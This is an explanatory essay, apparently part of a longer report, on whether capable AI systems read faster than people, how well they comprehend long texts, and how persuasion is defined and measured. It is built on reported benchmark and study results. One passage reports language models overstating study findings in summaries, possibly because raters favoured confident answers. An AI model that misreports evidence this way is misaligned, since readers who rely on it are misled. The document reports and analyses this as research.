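| 1,000 | 25 seconds | 100 times |
| 20,000 | 6.7 minutes | 6 times |
| 78,000 | 26 minutes | 1.6 times |
| 126,000 | 42 minutes | none |

Both assumptions about reasoning are realistic. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's output speed as 45 to 49 tokens per second, depending on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 27,000 output tokens per task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting and 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1, which achieved the same overall score. Those tasks include long office and coding work, so a model would often need fewer tokens for one paper.

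The comparison may understate the model's speed advantage, because the 42 minutes cover only reading. A scientist who reviews a paper may also spend an afternoon thinking about it. If she took four hours in all, the model with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would be about 36 times faster. This speed comparison doesn't show whether the model reasons as well in seven minutes as she does in an afternoon.

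### Measured speeds in 2026

Epoch AI timed how long several commercial models took to start replying to prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. The prompts contained text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and each included a different 16-digit number so that the provider could not reuse stored work. Every prompt ended with an instruction to answer "OK" without thinking.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds to read 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds to read 850,000, according to curves fitted to the measurements. A person would need about 2.6 hours for the shorter text and 45 hours for the longer one, so the model was about 7,000 to 9,000 times faster. The model's times include sending the text over the internet and waiting in the provider's queue. Commercial models can read faster than the worked example because providers use more and newer chips, and because many large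 models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token.

These figures measure how fast a model takes in text, since it can write "OK" without understanding any of it. Actual answers take much longer, and the time depends heavily on the effort setting. In tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra took 3 seconds to begin its answer at the lowest setting and 200 seconds at the highest. At 45 tokens per second, 200 seconds is enough for about 9,000 tokens of reasoning.

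Astra also scored higher when it took longer. On the company's index, it scored 43 at low effort with a 3-second wait, 52 at medium with 6 seconds, 55 at high with 37 seconds and 57 at maximum with 200 seconds. Most of the gain came from the first three extra seconds. Still, no setting combined the 3-second wait with the score of 57, so quoting those two figures together would misdescribe the system.

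### Changing the architecture

Older recurrent neural networks offer a first test of whether fast reading is a general property of capable designs. Such a network reads tokens in order and keeps a summary of everything so far, called its state, which it updates with each new token. In the classic versions, each update must finish before the next can begin, so the network reads no faster than it writes. At 50 tokens per second, it would take 4.4 minutes to read the 10,000-word paper. It would lose nearly all of the transformer's speed advantage but still read more than nine times faster than a person.

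Newer recurrent designs avoid most of this loss. In a state-space model, the update has a form such as h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂, where h is the state and a and b depend on the token. Combining two updates gives h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form. The computer can therefore work out the combined effects of page 1 and page 2 at the same time and join them afterwards. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) studied a recurrent design in which the time to read a text grows only in proportion to its length. The time to write each token does not depend on how much the model has read, whereas in an ordinary transformer it grows because each new token attends to everything before it.

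Transformers can change in the same direction. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones, which keeps the computation per token constant. Sparse attention selects a limited set of tokens from anywhere in the document. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, two open model families, use three layers of linear attention, which takes less computation, for every layer of full attention. This cuts the quadratic part of the work to a quarter. These shortcuts all limit what the model can look up directly in the text, which may affect its comprehension of long documents.

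Epoch AI's timings suggest that leading companies have made different design choices. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt took GPT-5.6 Sol another 0.136 seconds and Claude Sonnet 5 another 0.129 seconds. At a million tokens, the same addition took Sol 0.324 seconds, while Sonnet's time had not changed. Epoch AI infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models. The evidence is indirect, since neither company publishes its architecture and the provider's servers also affect the timings. Reading speed also changed between versions of one product, with GPT-6.1 Sol 77% slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens but 13% faster at 850,000.

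Architecture changes reading speed a great deal, but none of these changes slows a machine to human pace. Epoch AI extrapolated its curves to a hypothetical prompt of 10 million tokens, far longer than any it measured. At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol would take 2.2 seconds to read another 10,000 tokens. A person needs more than half an hour to read that many, so a design that read no faster than people would have to spend nearly a fifth of a second on each token.

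### A brain emulation

One proposed kind of AI, the brain emulation, could easily be that slow. It is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what building one would take, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define an emulation as successful if it produces the same behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference". An emulated historian would have the same abilities as the living one, but her reading speed would depend on the computer.

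They estimate that real-time emulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if simulating the firing of neurons is enough, 10²² if the electrical state of each part of a neuron matters too, and 10²⁵ if the emulation must also include the chemistry of cells. Experts at a workshop in 2007 mostly expected the requirement to fall somewhere in this range. On a computer that performed 10²² operations a second, the emulated historian would read the 10,000-word paper in a quarter of a second in the first case, 42 minutes in the second and 29 days in the third. The historian's general capability is the same in all three cases, so a design can be generally capable without reading fast.

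Most of the brain simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than biology. One, with 22 million neurons, took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. Reading the paper would take nearly six months at that rate. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the simulations were slow mostly because researchers chose the largest models their computers could handle. They expected even early emulations to run close to real time, which would still mean reading at about the human speed of 238 words per minute.

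Engineers might try to speed up reading by feeding text straight into the emulated brain, bypassing the simulated eyes. The studies of listening suggest that this would gain little if the brain's processing of language is the bottleneck. The laboratory record of 800 words per minute suggests that a larger gain may be possible, but even that speed is only a little over three times the average.

There might also be economic reasons to run emulations slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* summarises an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. Halving an emulation's speed roughly halves the cost of its computing power but doesn't change how much memory it needs. As long as computing power is the main expense, the total cost falls by nearly half, and many owners would find this worthwhile.

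The claim about nearly every design covers unbuilt ones, so a human brain emulation is relevant. It would be a highly capable reader with no built-in advantage in speed. The example is weaker because nobody has built such an emulation and perhaps nobody can. Emulating one historian would also not give a system that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks, although a group of emulated experts from many fields might.

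### A reader that deliberates over every page

Developers could also make a slow reader out of an existing language model by training it to stop after every 500-word page and write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, it would take 200 seconds per page and 67 minutes for the 20-page paper, which is slower than an average person. This design may even be reasonable, since someone checking a mathematical proof spends far longer than that on a page.

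Defenders of generality can reply that the system still takes in each page in a fraction of a second, and that only its reasoning afterwards is slow. They are right if reading speed means text taken in per minute and the reasoning time is excluded. But Brysbaert's figure of 238 words per minute for people includes their pauses over difficult sentences, so the system's reasoning time should count too. A better reply is that the system could skip the reasoning if someone asked it to, so it is able to read fast even if it tends not to. This reply works if the system could analyse the paper just as well without the reasoning. If it needs the reasoning to match a skilled person, then it is slow at that level of capability.

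### The case for generality

The best argument that every capable system would read fast is based on hardware. A digital system can run the same program faster on a faster computer, which its owner can usually buy or build. Neurons can't be sped up this way. An emulation that reads at human speed this year could read at twice human speed once computers were twice as fast, even if no one improved the emulation itself.

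Training gives another reason to expect capable systems to read fast. Language models become capable by processing enormous amounts of text, say ten trillion tokens, which would take one person about 60,000 years at the human rate of 5.3 tokens per second. Any design that learns this way must therefore be able to process text quickly, or at least in great quantity. Recurrent networks lost ground to transformers partly because they had to read text in order, which made them slow to train. But this link between capability and reading speed holds only for systems that learn from vast amounts of text. People become capable with far less, and a brain emulation would start with whatever the original brain had learned.

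Copies of a system can also divide up the reading. A thousand real-time emulations could read a thousand papers in 42 minutes, while one would need 700 hours. People can divide up a library too, but training another specialist takes decades, while copying a file takes minutes.

Faster hardware speeds up reading more easily than generation, because generation cannot spread its steps over more chips in the same way. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that the delay for each token grows with the square root of the model's size and shrinks with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can move data. Halving the delay would therefore take eight times the bandwidth, or a model a quarter of the size, which would probably be less capable.

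Running more copies of a model raises throughput but does not speed up any one chain of thought. Suppose a doctor wants conclusions from 100 papers and uses the 70-billion-weight model from before. A hundred copies each read one paper and write a 400-token summary, which takes 13 seconds. One copy then reads all the summaries in about 14 seconds and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning about them, which takes 400 seconds. The whole job takes about seven minutes. A single copy doing every step in turn would need 28 minutes, so a hundred copies make the job only four times as fast. Adding another hundred would not help, because nearly all the remaining time is spent on one copy's reasoning.

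### Amdahl's law

This pattern is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose a fraction f of a job must go at the old pace and the rest becomes s times faster. The whole job then becomes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. However large s is, this can never exceed 1/f. If a tenth of the work must go at human pace, the whole cannot be more than ten times faster.

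Suppose the doctor would take 70 hours to read the 100 papers herself and about 8 more to telephone their authors about missing data, so the calls are a tenth of the job. If a model that reasons at length does the reading only 6 times faster than she would, the whole job becomes 4 times faster. A model that reads 540 times faster than she does would finish the reading in 8 minutes and make the whole job 9.8 times faster. Raising the model's reading speed to 9,000 times hers would only increase this to 10, because the calls would still take about 8 hours.

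The law assumes a fixed division of work, but faster reading can change that division. The doctor might choose to cover 10,000 papers instead of finishing 100 sooner. If only a few of those papers had missing data, the telephone calls would be a smaller share of the job. She might also let the model write to the authors, though they would still reply at their own pace.

### When computing power is scarce

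There may not be enough chips to run the copies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity for running models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on indirect measures, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Companies are also finding cheaper ways to serve models. If the estimates are right, however, prices for the best models will rise and many users will move to smaller ones.

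Long reading jobs use up computing capacity especially fast. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's latest chips, all running a model like Kimi K2.6, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, or about ten research papers, the figure fell to 500 million. In a shortage, someone who wants a model to read a whole literature might therefore have to wait or settle for a less capable one.

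## Reading well: comprehension, memory and judgement across a literature

A system that takes in a thousand papers in an afternoon may still understand them badly. Saying that an AI "has read the literature" could mean that the papers were in its training data, that their text is in its context window, that it can find the relevant passages, or that it can weigh and combine their findings. A system can be excellent at finding passages and still draw poor conclusions from them.

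### What training leaves in the model

Pre-training stores what a model reads as changes to its weights, not as files. After the model has trained on one passage, trillions of other tokens go on changing the same weights. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the boiling point of water, leaves a strong trace, but the dose in one trial of forty patients may leave almost none.

The model also has no dependable record of where it learned something. It has learned what references look like much better than it has learned most individual ones, so if a student asks for a reference, it may combine a real author, a fitting title and a suitable journal that never appeared together.

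Facts from training can also be hard for a model to use. In *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023), GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Models have much less trouble with such reversals when the relevant sentence is in the prompt. A paper is therefore usually more useful to a model in its context window than in its training data.

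### Learning from less text

Learning through training also takes a great deal of text. Warstadt and colleagues, who ran the BabyLM Challenge (2023), a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of language, estimated that a child is exposed to no more than about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a family of open models, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as much. Liu, Lin and colleagues report in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that even MPT-30B, a much smaller project, began with a trillion tokens. That is about 750 billion words, or 7,500 times the child's total.

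High reading speed does not make up for this. A system that read 9,000 times as fast as a person, about the top rate in Epoch AI's timings, would still take 12 times as long to read Llama's training text as a person would take to read 100 million words. Companies avoid the wait by dividing the text among thousands of chips.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A child also sees and touches things, gets answers to questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Llama 3.1 learned several languages, programming and a good deal of medicine from its 11 trillion words, while the child mostly learned to talk. But the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

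Models can learn from far less text when it is in the context window. Google's Gemini team (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences. The team reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences, and little from the grammar's explanations. The model could also learn from so little only because it had already learned how languages work from trillions of tokens. This kind of learning is temporary, because the model's weights don't change, so the next conversation starts without the text unless the operator supplies it again.

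### Finding a sentence in a long document

A model may not use all the text in its context window. Liu and colleagues gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and they varied its position. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when it had no passages and relied on its training. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could score below 56.1%, which is worse than with no passages at all.

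The order of processing probably explains some of this. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so a model given the question at the end processes every document before it reaches the question. When Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the text, models became nearly perfect at looking up a random code in a long list, but the pattern for questions about documents hardly changed. Encoder-decoders, an older type of model, have an encoder in which every input token can attend to both earlier and later ones. They were fairly insensitive to position, provided the input was no longer than those they had trained on.

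This pattern has not held up everywhere. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the position test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the text nearest the end. With long inputs, they often did better on facts in the middle than on facts at the start.

Most tests of long reading have used some version of the "needle in a haystack", in which a researcher hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. Models came to score almost perfectly on these tests. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models were succeeding by matching words, since the question and the hidden sentence usually share most of their wording. They wrote questions and hidden sentences with almost no words in common. For example, the hidden sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character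 has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

They put 58 such pairs into text from books, with each sentence at 26 positions in five different haystacks, for 7,540 tests at each length. They defined a model's effective length as the longest text at which it kept 85% of its score on short ones.

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Effective length (tokens) | Score on short texts | Score at 32,000 tokens |
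|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 8,000 | 99.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128,000 | 2,000 | 94.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 2,000 | 92.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 4,000 | 87.6% | 29.8% |

At 32,000 tokens, less than the length of three long research papers, ten of the twelve models scored less than half what they had scored on short texts. Writing out their reasoning helped the models, but they still did worse on longer texts, especially beyond 16,000 tokens.

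Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention mechanism, and a simplified calculation shows how that could happen. The attention formula takes the exponential of each relevance score and divides it by the total. Suppose the important token scores s points higher than each of n other tokens, which all score the same. Its share of the attention is then

eˢ / (eˢ + n).

If the question and the sentence share a distinctive word, the token's score might exceed each other token's by s = 12, and it would get 99% of the attention among 1,000 others and 84% among 32,000. If they are related only in meaning, s might be 8, and the token's share would fall from 75% among 1,000 others to 9% among 32,000. A real model has many attention heads and the other tokens' scores are unequal, but tokens compete for attention in the same way within each head.

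### Context rot

Longer documents often come with harder questions, so a low score on a long text may not be due to its length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the questions the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models at eight text lengths, with the answer placed at 11 different positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and answer were less similar in wording. The answer's position made no notable difference in these tests.

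The surrounding text also affected accuracy. Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and added sentences about advice from a professor or a high school classmate. Even one of these sentences lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a wrong one confidently. All 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into a random order. This would be surprising in a human reader, and Chroma has no explanation for it.

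In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did much better when given only the roughly 300 relevant tokens than when given the full history of about 113,000. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that picks out relevant text for models, but it published its code, and others have found the same decline. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and they more often invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. Even a model with 405 billion weights did worse than several much smaller ones at 128,000 tokens.

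### Where the newest models stand

Companies now report results on MRCR, a harder test of retrieval. A long conversation contains several near-identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third. R&D World reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but 26.3% at a million. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at a million tokens and Opus 4.6 scored 76%.

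OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of between 512,000 and a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on those half as long. These scores come mostly from the models' own makers, but if they are right, the best models can now almost always find a specific item in a text as long as several novels.

This improvement did not follow general capability closely. All Things How, a technology site, reports from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 87.6% of the problems on a software engineering test, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. But on MRCR at a million tokens, Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2%, compared with 78.3% for Opus 4.6. A secondary report is fairly weak evidence, and both models remained strong overall. Still, the newer model was better at much of its work but far worse at finding things in long texts, as we would expect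 if that ability depends on design.

### Following a chain and combining the pieces

Finding one item is only part of reading a literature. A scientist may also need to work out that one paper relies on a second, which took its data from a third. Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, tested a simple version of this task. They gave eight models the reference lists of real papers, hidden among unrelated text in prompts of about 200,000 tokens, and asked whether a chain of citations connected two of the papers. They built the chains from papers published since April 2026 so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

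Accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75% with eight papers in the chain and 54% with 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed above 80% up to 16 papers, then dropped to 59%. On yes-or-no questions about chains of 16 or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time, which is no more accurate than guessing.

Tran and Saparov suspected that these models were giving up early. To test this, they took multiple-choice questions and added the option that none of the listed papers was connected, which was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, fell from 68% to 14% accuracy and wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Increasing the unrelated text to 922,000 tokens had no statistically significant effect, though with at most 100 questions per setting, the study could have missed a moderate one. Greater reasoning effort did not reliably improve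 accuracy.

Searching for a citation chain is an unusual task, and a model that could run code might write a short program to do it. Other tests are closer to ordinary reading. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), people who had read recent novels wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about them, one true and one false. Human readers found these easy. GPT-4o, the best model tested, judged both statements correctly for only 55.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

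Models have improved since, but they still lose many marks on tasks that require combining information. Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote 100 questions that require reasoning across several documents, and the best models of August 2025 answered about 70% correctly. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 60%, or 66.7% when it reasons step by step.

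Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests some of the newest models on pulling together long, fragmented medical records, as insurance and healthcare reviewers do. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.7%. Astra's MRCR score suggests that it could find almost any single entry in such a file, so the harder part is presumably knowing which entries belong together and noticing what is missing. The pass rates do not show how an experienced reviewer would do on the same files, so they cannot settle whether the models read better than people.

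### Searching a literature that does not fit

Many fields have tens of thousands of papers, far more than fit in a million-token context window, so systems for literature work search first. They usually divide every paper into passages and use a model to turn each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system also turns each question into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and puts them in the context window. The language model then writes an answer from them.

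This method fails if the right passage uses unfamiliar terms and the search misses it. It can also fetch passages that look relevant but are not. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the right passage, and found that adding passages chosen by a search engine lowered accuracy more than adding the same number of random ones. Even so, on a different set of tasks, giving the model a selection worked better than giving it the full text. Liu and colleagues found that fetching 50 passages instead of 20 improved accuracy by only about 1 to 1.5%, so fetching more is not always worthwhile.

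A model may also ignore the passages and answer from its training. If the passages and the training agree, nobody can tell from the answer which it used. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes one way to check, which is to hide a statement that contradicts common knowledge and require the model to cite its evidence.

### Comparisons with experts

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built an early search-based system called PaperQA2. FutureHouse's paper *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) compared it with biology researchers on multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Both sides could decline to answer. PaperQA2 was right on 85% of the questions it answered, compared with 74% for the researchers. Its answers were more reliable because it declined more questions,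 about 22% compared with about 8% for the researchers. Of all the questions, PaperQA2 got 66% right and the researchers got 68%, so whether it was "superhuman" on this test depends on how refusals are counted.

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft and searches again. Its developers, Asai and colleagues (2024), asked experts to compare its answers with ones written by other experts. The experts preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small model with 8 billion weights, and 70% when it used GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time, so search made most of the difference between the two GPT-4o results. GPT-4o without search also invented 78 to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as the experts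 did.

The most impressive comparison is in systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find and combine every study relevant to a question, such as whether a drug works. Two people normally screen thousands of abstracts independently and then copy results out of the studies that qualify. Cao and colleagues (2025) built otto-SR, which does this with language models. By their own measurements, it found 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and was about as good at rejecting the rest. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. They also used it to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful work, and said it did in two days what would normally take about 12 years of labour.

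If these results hold up, in 2025 an AI system was already better than trained reviewers at two important parts of reading a literature, using language models that are now old. But the makers of all three systems ran the comparisons themselves, and in two cases they also wrote the test questions. Screening is also a well-defined task, because the researchers decide in advance what counts as eligible. There is more room for disagreement about which question to ask, or whether a badly run trial deserves any weight, and accuracy on those decisions is harder to measure.

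### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can be wrong even when every study in it is real. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in 80 adults with mild arthritis over six weeks. Summarizing this as "the drug reduces arthritis pain" turns a result about 80 people into a claim about everyone with the disease.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten models for over-general conclusions. ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of an over-general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and the models overgeneralised more when the prompt asked for accuracy.

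These results show what models tended to do in 2025, which may differ from what they could do. A model that found the number of patients in the text can presumably repeat it, and companies could train the habit away by rewarding cautious summaries. Post-training may have caused the problem, if people who rated the answers liked short, confident ones. Peters and Chin-Yee's results are still evidence against the idea that a more capable model automatically reports evidence more carefully.

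### How small errors add up

Suppose a system interprets each paper correctly 95% of the time, and a conclusion requires it to interpret ten papers correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, the system would need to interpret each paper correctly about 99.5% of the time.

The chance of reading all ten papers correctly depends on how much the errors overlap. It stays at 95% if the system makes all its errors on the same occasions, perhaps because one unfamiliar method confuses it in every paper, and falls to 50% if its errors never coincide. If a conclusion needs only eight of the ten papers to be read correctly, the chance is about 99%, assuming independent errors. Systematic reviews that average many studies benefit from this tolerance, but long arguments in which each step depends on the last do not.

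People have the same problem. If errors were independent, then at the accuracy Cao and colleagues report for extracting data, a human reviewer would get ten data points all correct about 10% of the time and otto-SR about 49% of the time. Reviewers reduce errors by checking one another's work. If two people each independently misread 5% of papers, and they always notice and correct disagreements, only about one paper in 400 will be misread by both. Two copies of a language model are likely to misread the same papers, so a second copy may catch far fewer errors than a second person would. Using models from different companies should help, unless they have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

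Real models' success does not always fall as smoothly as this calculation implies. At 95% accuracy per step, success would fall steadily to 44% at 16 steps and 32% at 22. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on chains of deduction of different lengths. GPT-5.5 kept high accuracy up to 16 steps and declined at 20 to 22, while Claude Opus 4.7 deteriorated sharply between 14 and 16. All the texts fitted easily within the models' context windows. A model's accuracy on short chains may therefore be a poor guide to the length at which it will fail.

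### Faults of design and faults any reader would have

Some of these failures come from particular model designs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusted how a model handles token positions according to the question. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Modarressi and colleagues' test from 28.5% to 46.1%. Much of the problem remained at 32,000 tokens, where the score rose from 17.2% to only 29.1%. Compressing the text before the model read it lowered the average to 19.7%, presumably because the compression removed clues whose importance was not obvious. Invented references and the inability to reverse a fact also depend on how models learn, and giving the model the source text largely avoids both.

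Removing basic comprehension from a system would damage its general capability, so a highly capable system must read about as well as skilled people. It need not read better than they do. An emulation of a historian, for example, would make the same mistakes as the living historian.

Other difficulties come with any limited memory. A memory of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible states, so it cannot distinguish more than 2ᵇ texts. Someone who reads a library larger than her memory must forget some of it before she knows what anyone will ask, and then go back to the books. Recurrent networks with a fixed-size state have the same limit. A transformer with full attention avoids it, but needs more memory as the text grows. People as well as models can also confuse similar studies, such as two trials of similar drugs with similar names.

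Better reading cannot fix a misleading literature. If a drug's disappointing trials never reach a journal, a system that understands every published paper perfectly will still overestimate how well the drug works, unless it also checks the registries where researchers announce trials before they begin.

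## What persuasion is, and what limits it

Persuasion differs from reading a paper because the listener can resist. She has opinions before the conversation starts, may distrust the speaker, and can refuse to change her mind however good the argument is. A system could therefore know a subject perfectly and still fail to persuade its audience.

### Informing, manipulation, coercion and payment

The philosopher McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, defines persuasion roughly as intentionally influencing someone's attitudes or behaviour without coercion, force or manipulation. A woman who admires a political commentator might adopt his view of taxes merely on learning what it is, but he has not persuaded her if he never tried to. Many people doubt that a language model intends anything, so McKenna treats AI as a technology that people use to persuade, like radio or television. The four claims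 do not depend on whether models have intentions. They concern whether messages aimed at changing minds succeed, and the aim can come from an operator's instructions or from training.

Informing someone means telling them something so that they know it, whatever they then decide. A doctor who tells a smoker that his scan shows early lung damage is informing him if she would tell any patient with that scan. She is also persuading him if she brings it up because she wants him to stop smoking. Some economists don't make this distinction. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), for example, defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information.

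Manipulation changes a person's mind by bypassing their judgement. A charity that helps thousands of children might put one child's photograph on its appeal because donors respond to a single face. The photograph is genuine, but it isn't evidence of how well the charity spends their money. One test for manipulation is whether the appeal would still work on donors who knew why the charity chose the photograph. Many would probably still give, so it is unclear whether the appeal is manipulative.

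Coercion attaches a penalty to refusal. If a manager gives her staff excellent reasons for working on Saturday, an employee who agrees may not know whether he agreed because of the reasons or because he feared for his job. McKenna mentions a similar worry, that the force of an argument may be inseparable from the power of the person making it.

Paying someone to agree changes what she gains by agreeing, but not what she believes. A free month of a software product gives the customer a month's use and also lets her learn whether she likes it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) treat free trials as persuasion because of what the customer learns.

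Experiments rarely make these distinctions. They usually count any change of mind that follows a conversation, even if a false statement produced it, so a high score may partly reflect manipulation.

### The same persuader before different audiences

Which of two speakers is more persuasive can depend on who is listening. Suppose a retired officer and a young economist each argue for higher defence spending. The officer raises support by 8 points among veterans and not at all among students. The economist raises it by 3 points among veterans and 5 among students. In a hall with 70% veterans and 30% students, the officer raises support by 5.6 points on average and the economist by 3.6. With 70% students and 30% veterans, the officer raises it by 2.4 points and the economist by 4.4.

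The claim that AI persuades better than people is incomplete without an audience and a topic. It may also go out of date, because audiences learn. A telephone fraud that fooled thousands of people last year may fool very few after newspapers have described it. Reading is different, since a paper doesn't get harder to understand after many people have understood it. To test whether persuasiveness is part of general capability, researchers therefore have to hold the audience fixed, ideally by assigning listeners to persuaders at random.

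### Four ways to measure it

The easiest way to measure persuasion is to ask people how convincing they find a message. This needs no control group, but people often call a message convincing because they already agreed with it.

Measuring attitude change takes more work, because it needs a randomly chosen control group and surveys before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' attitudes afterwards, often measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers can also measure behaviour, such as whether people vote or donate, and persistence, which is how much of the effect remains after weeks or months.

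One message can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a health service sends an essay in favour of flu vaccination to 40,000 patients and nothing to another 40,000. Readers rate the essay 8 out of 10 for how convincing it is. Their average intention to get vaccinated rises from 50 to 58 on a 100-point scale, but news of an outbreak also raises the control group's average to 54, so the essay's effect is 4 points. A month later the difference is 1 point. By the end of winter, 31% of the readers have had the vaccine, compared with 30% of the control group.

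The essay received very high ratings but led only one patient in a hundred to get vaccinated. Some readers may have fully agreed with it but been unable to get to the clinic during its opening hours. A text message offering a Saturday appointment might seem much less convincing but lead to more vaccinations.

Changes in behaviour also take much larger studies to detect than changes in attitude. If 30% of people would get vaccinated anyway, researchers need about 33,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference at the usual significance level. To detect a 4-point shift in attitude, they need only about 600 per group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. This probably helps explain why many studies measure only attitudes. Stafford cautions in *Language models are persuasive* that the changes people report after talking to an AI may not last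 long or lead to much action. He adds that people persuaded by one side will probably hear from the other side too, especially during an election. Experiments with a single persuader don't measure the effect of that competition.

### What a rational listener will allow

Even a perfect persuader faces a limit if the listener reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow's listener follows Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and she knows how the persuader chose the evidence. Before she sees it, she cannot expect it to move her belief in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have moved already. The beliefs she might end up with, each weighted by its probability, must therefore average out to the belief she started with:

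Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

Here μ₀ is her belief beforehand, μ is a belief she might hold afterwards, and τ(μ) is the probability that she ends up holding it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a judge who must convict or acquit. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction even if the defendant is innocent. He chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

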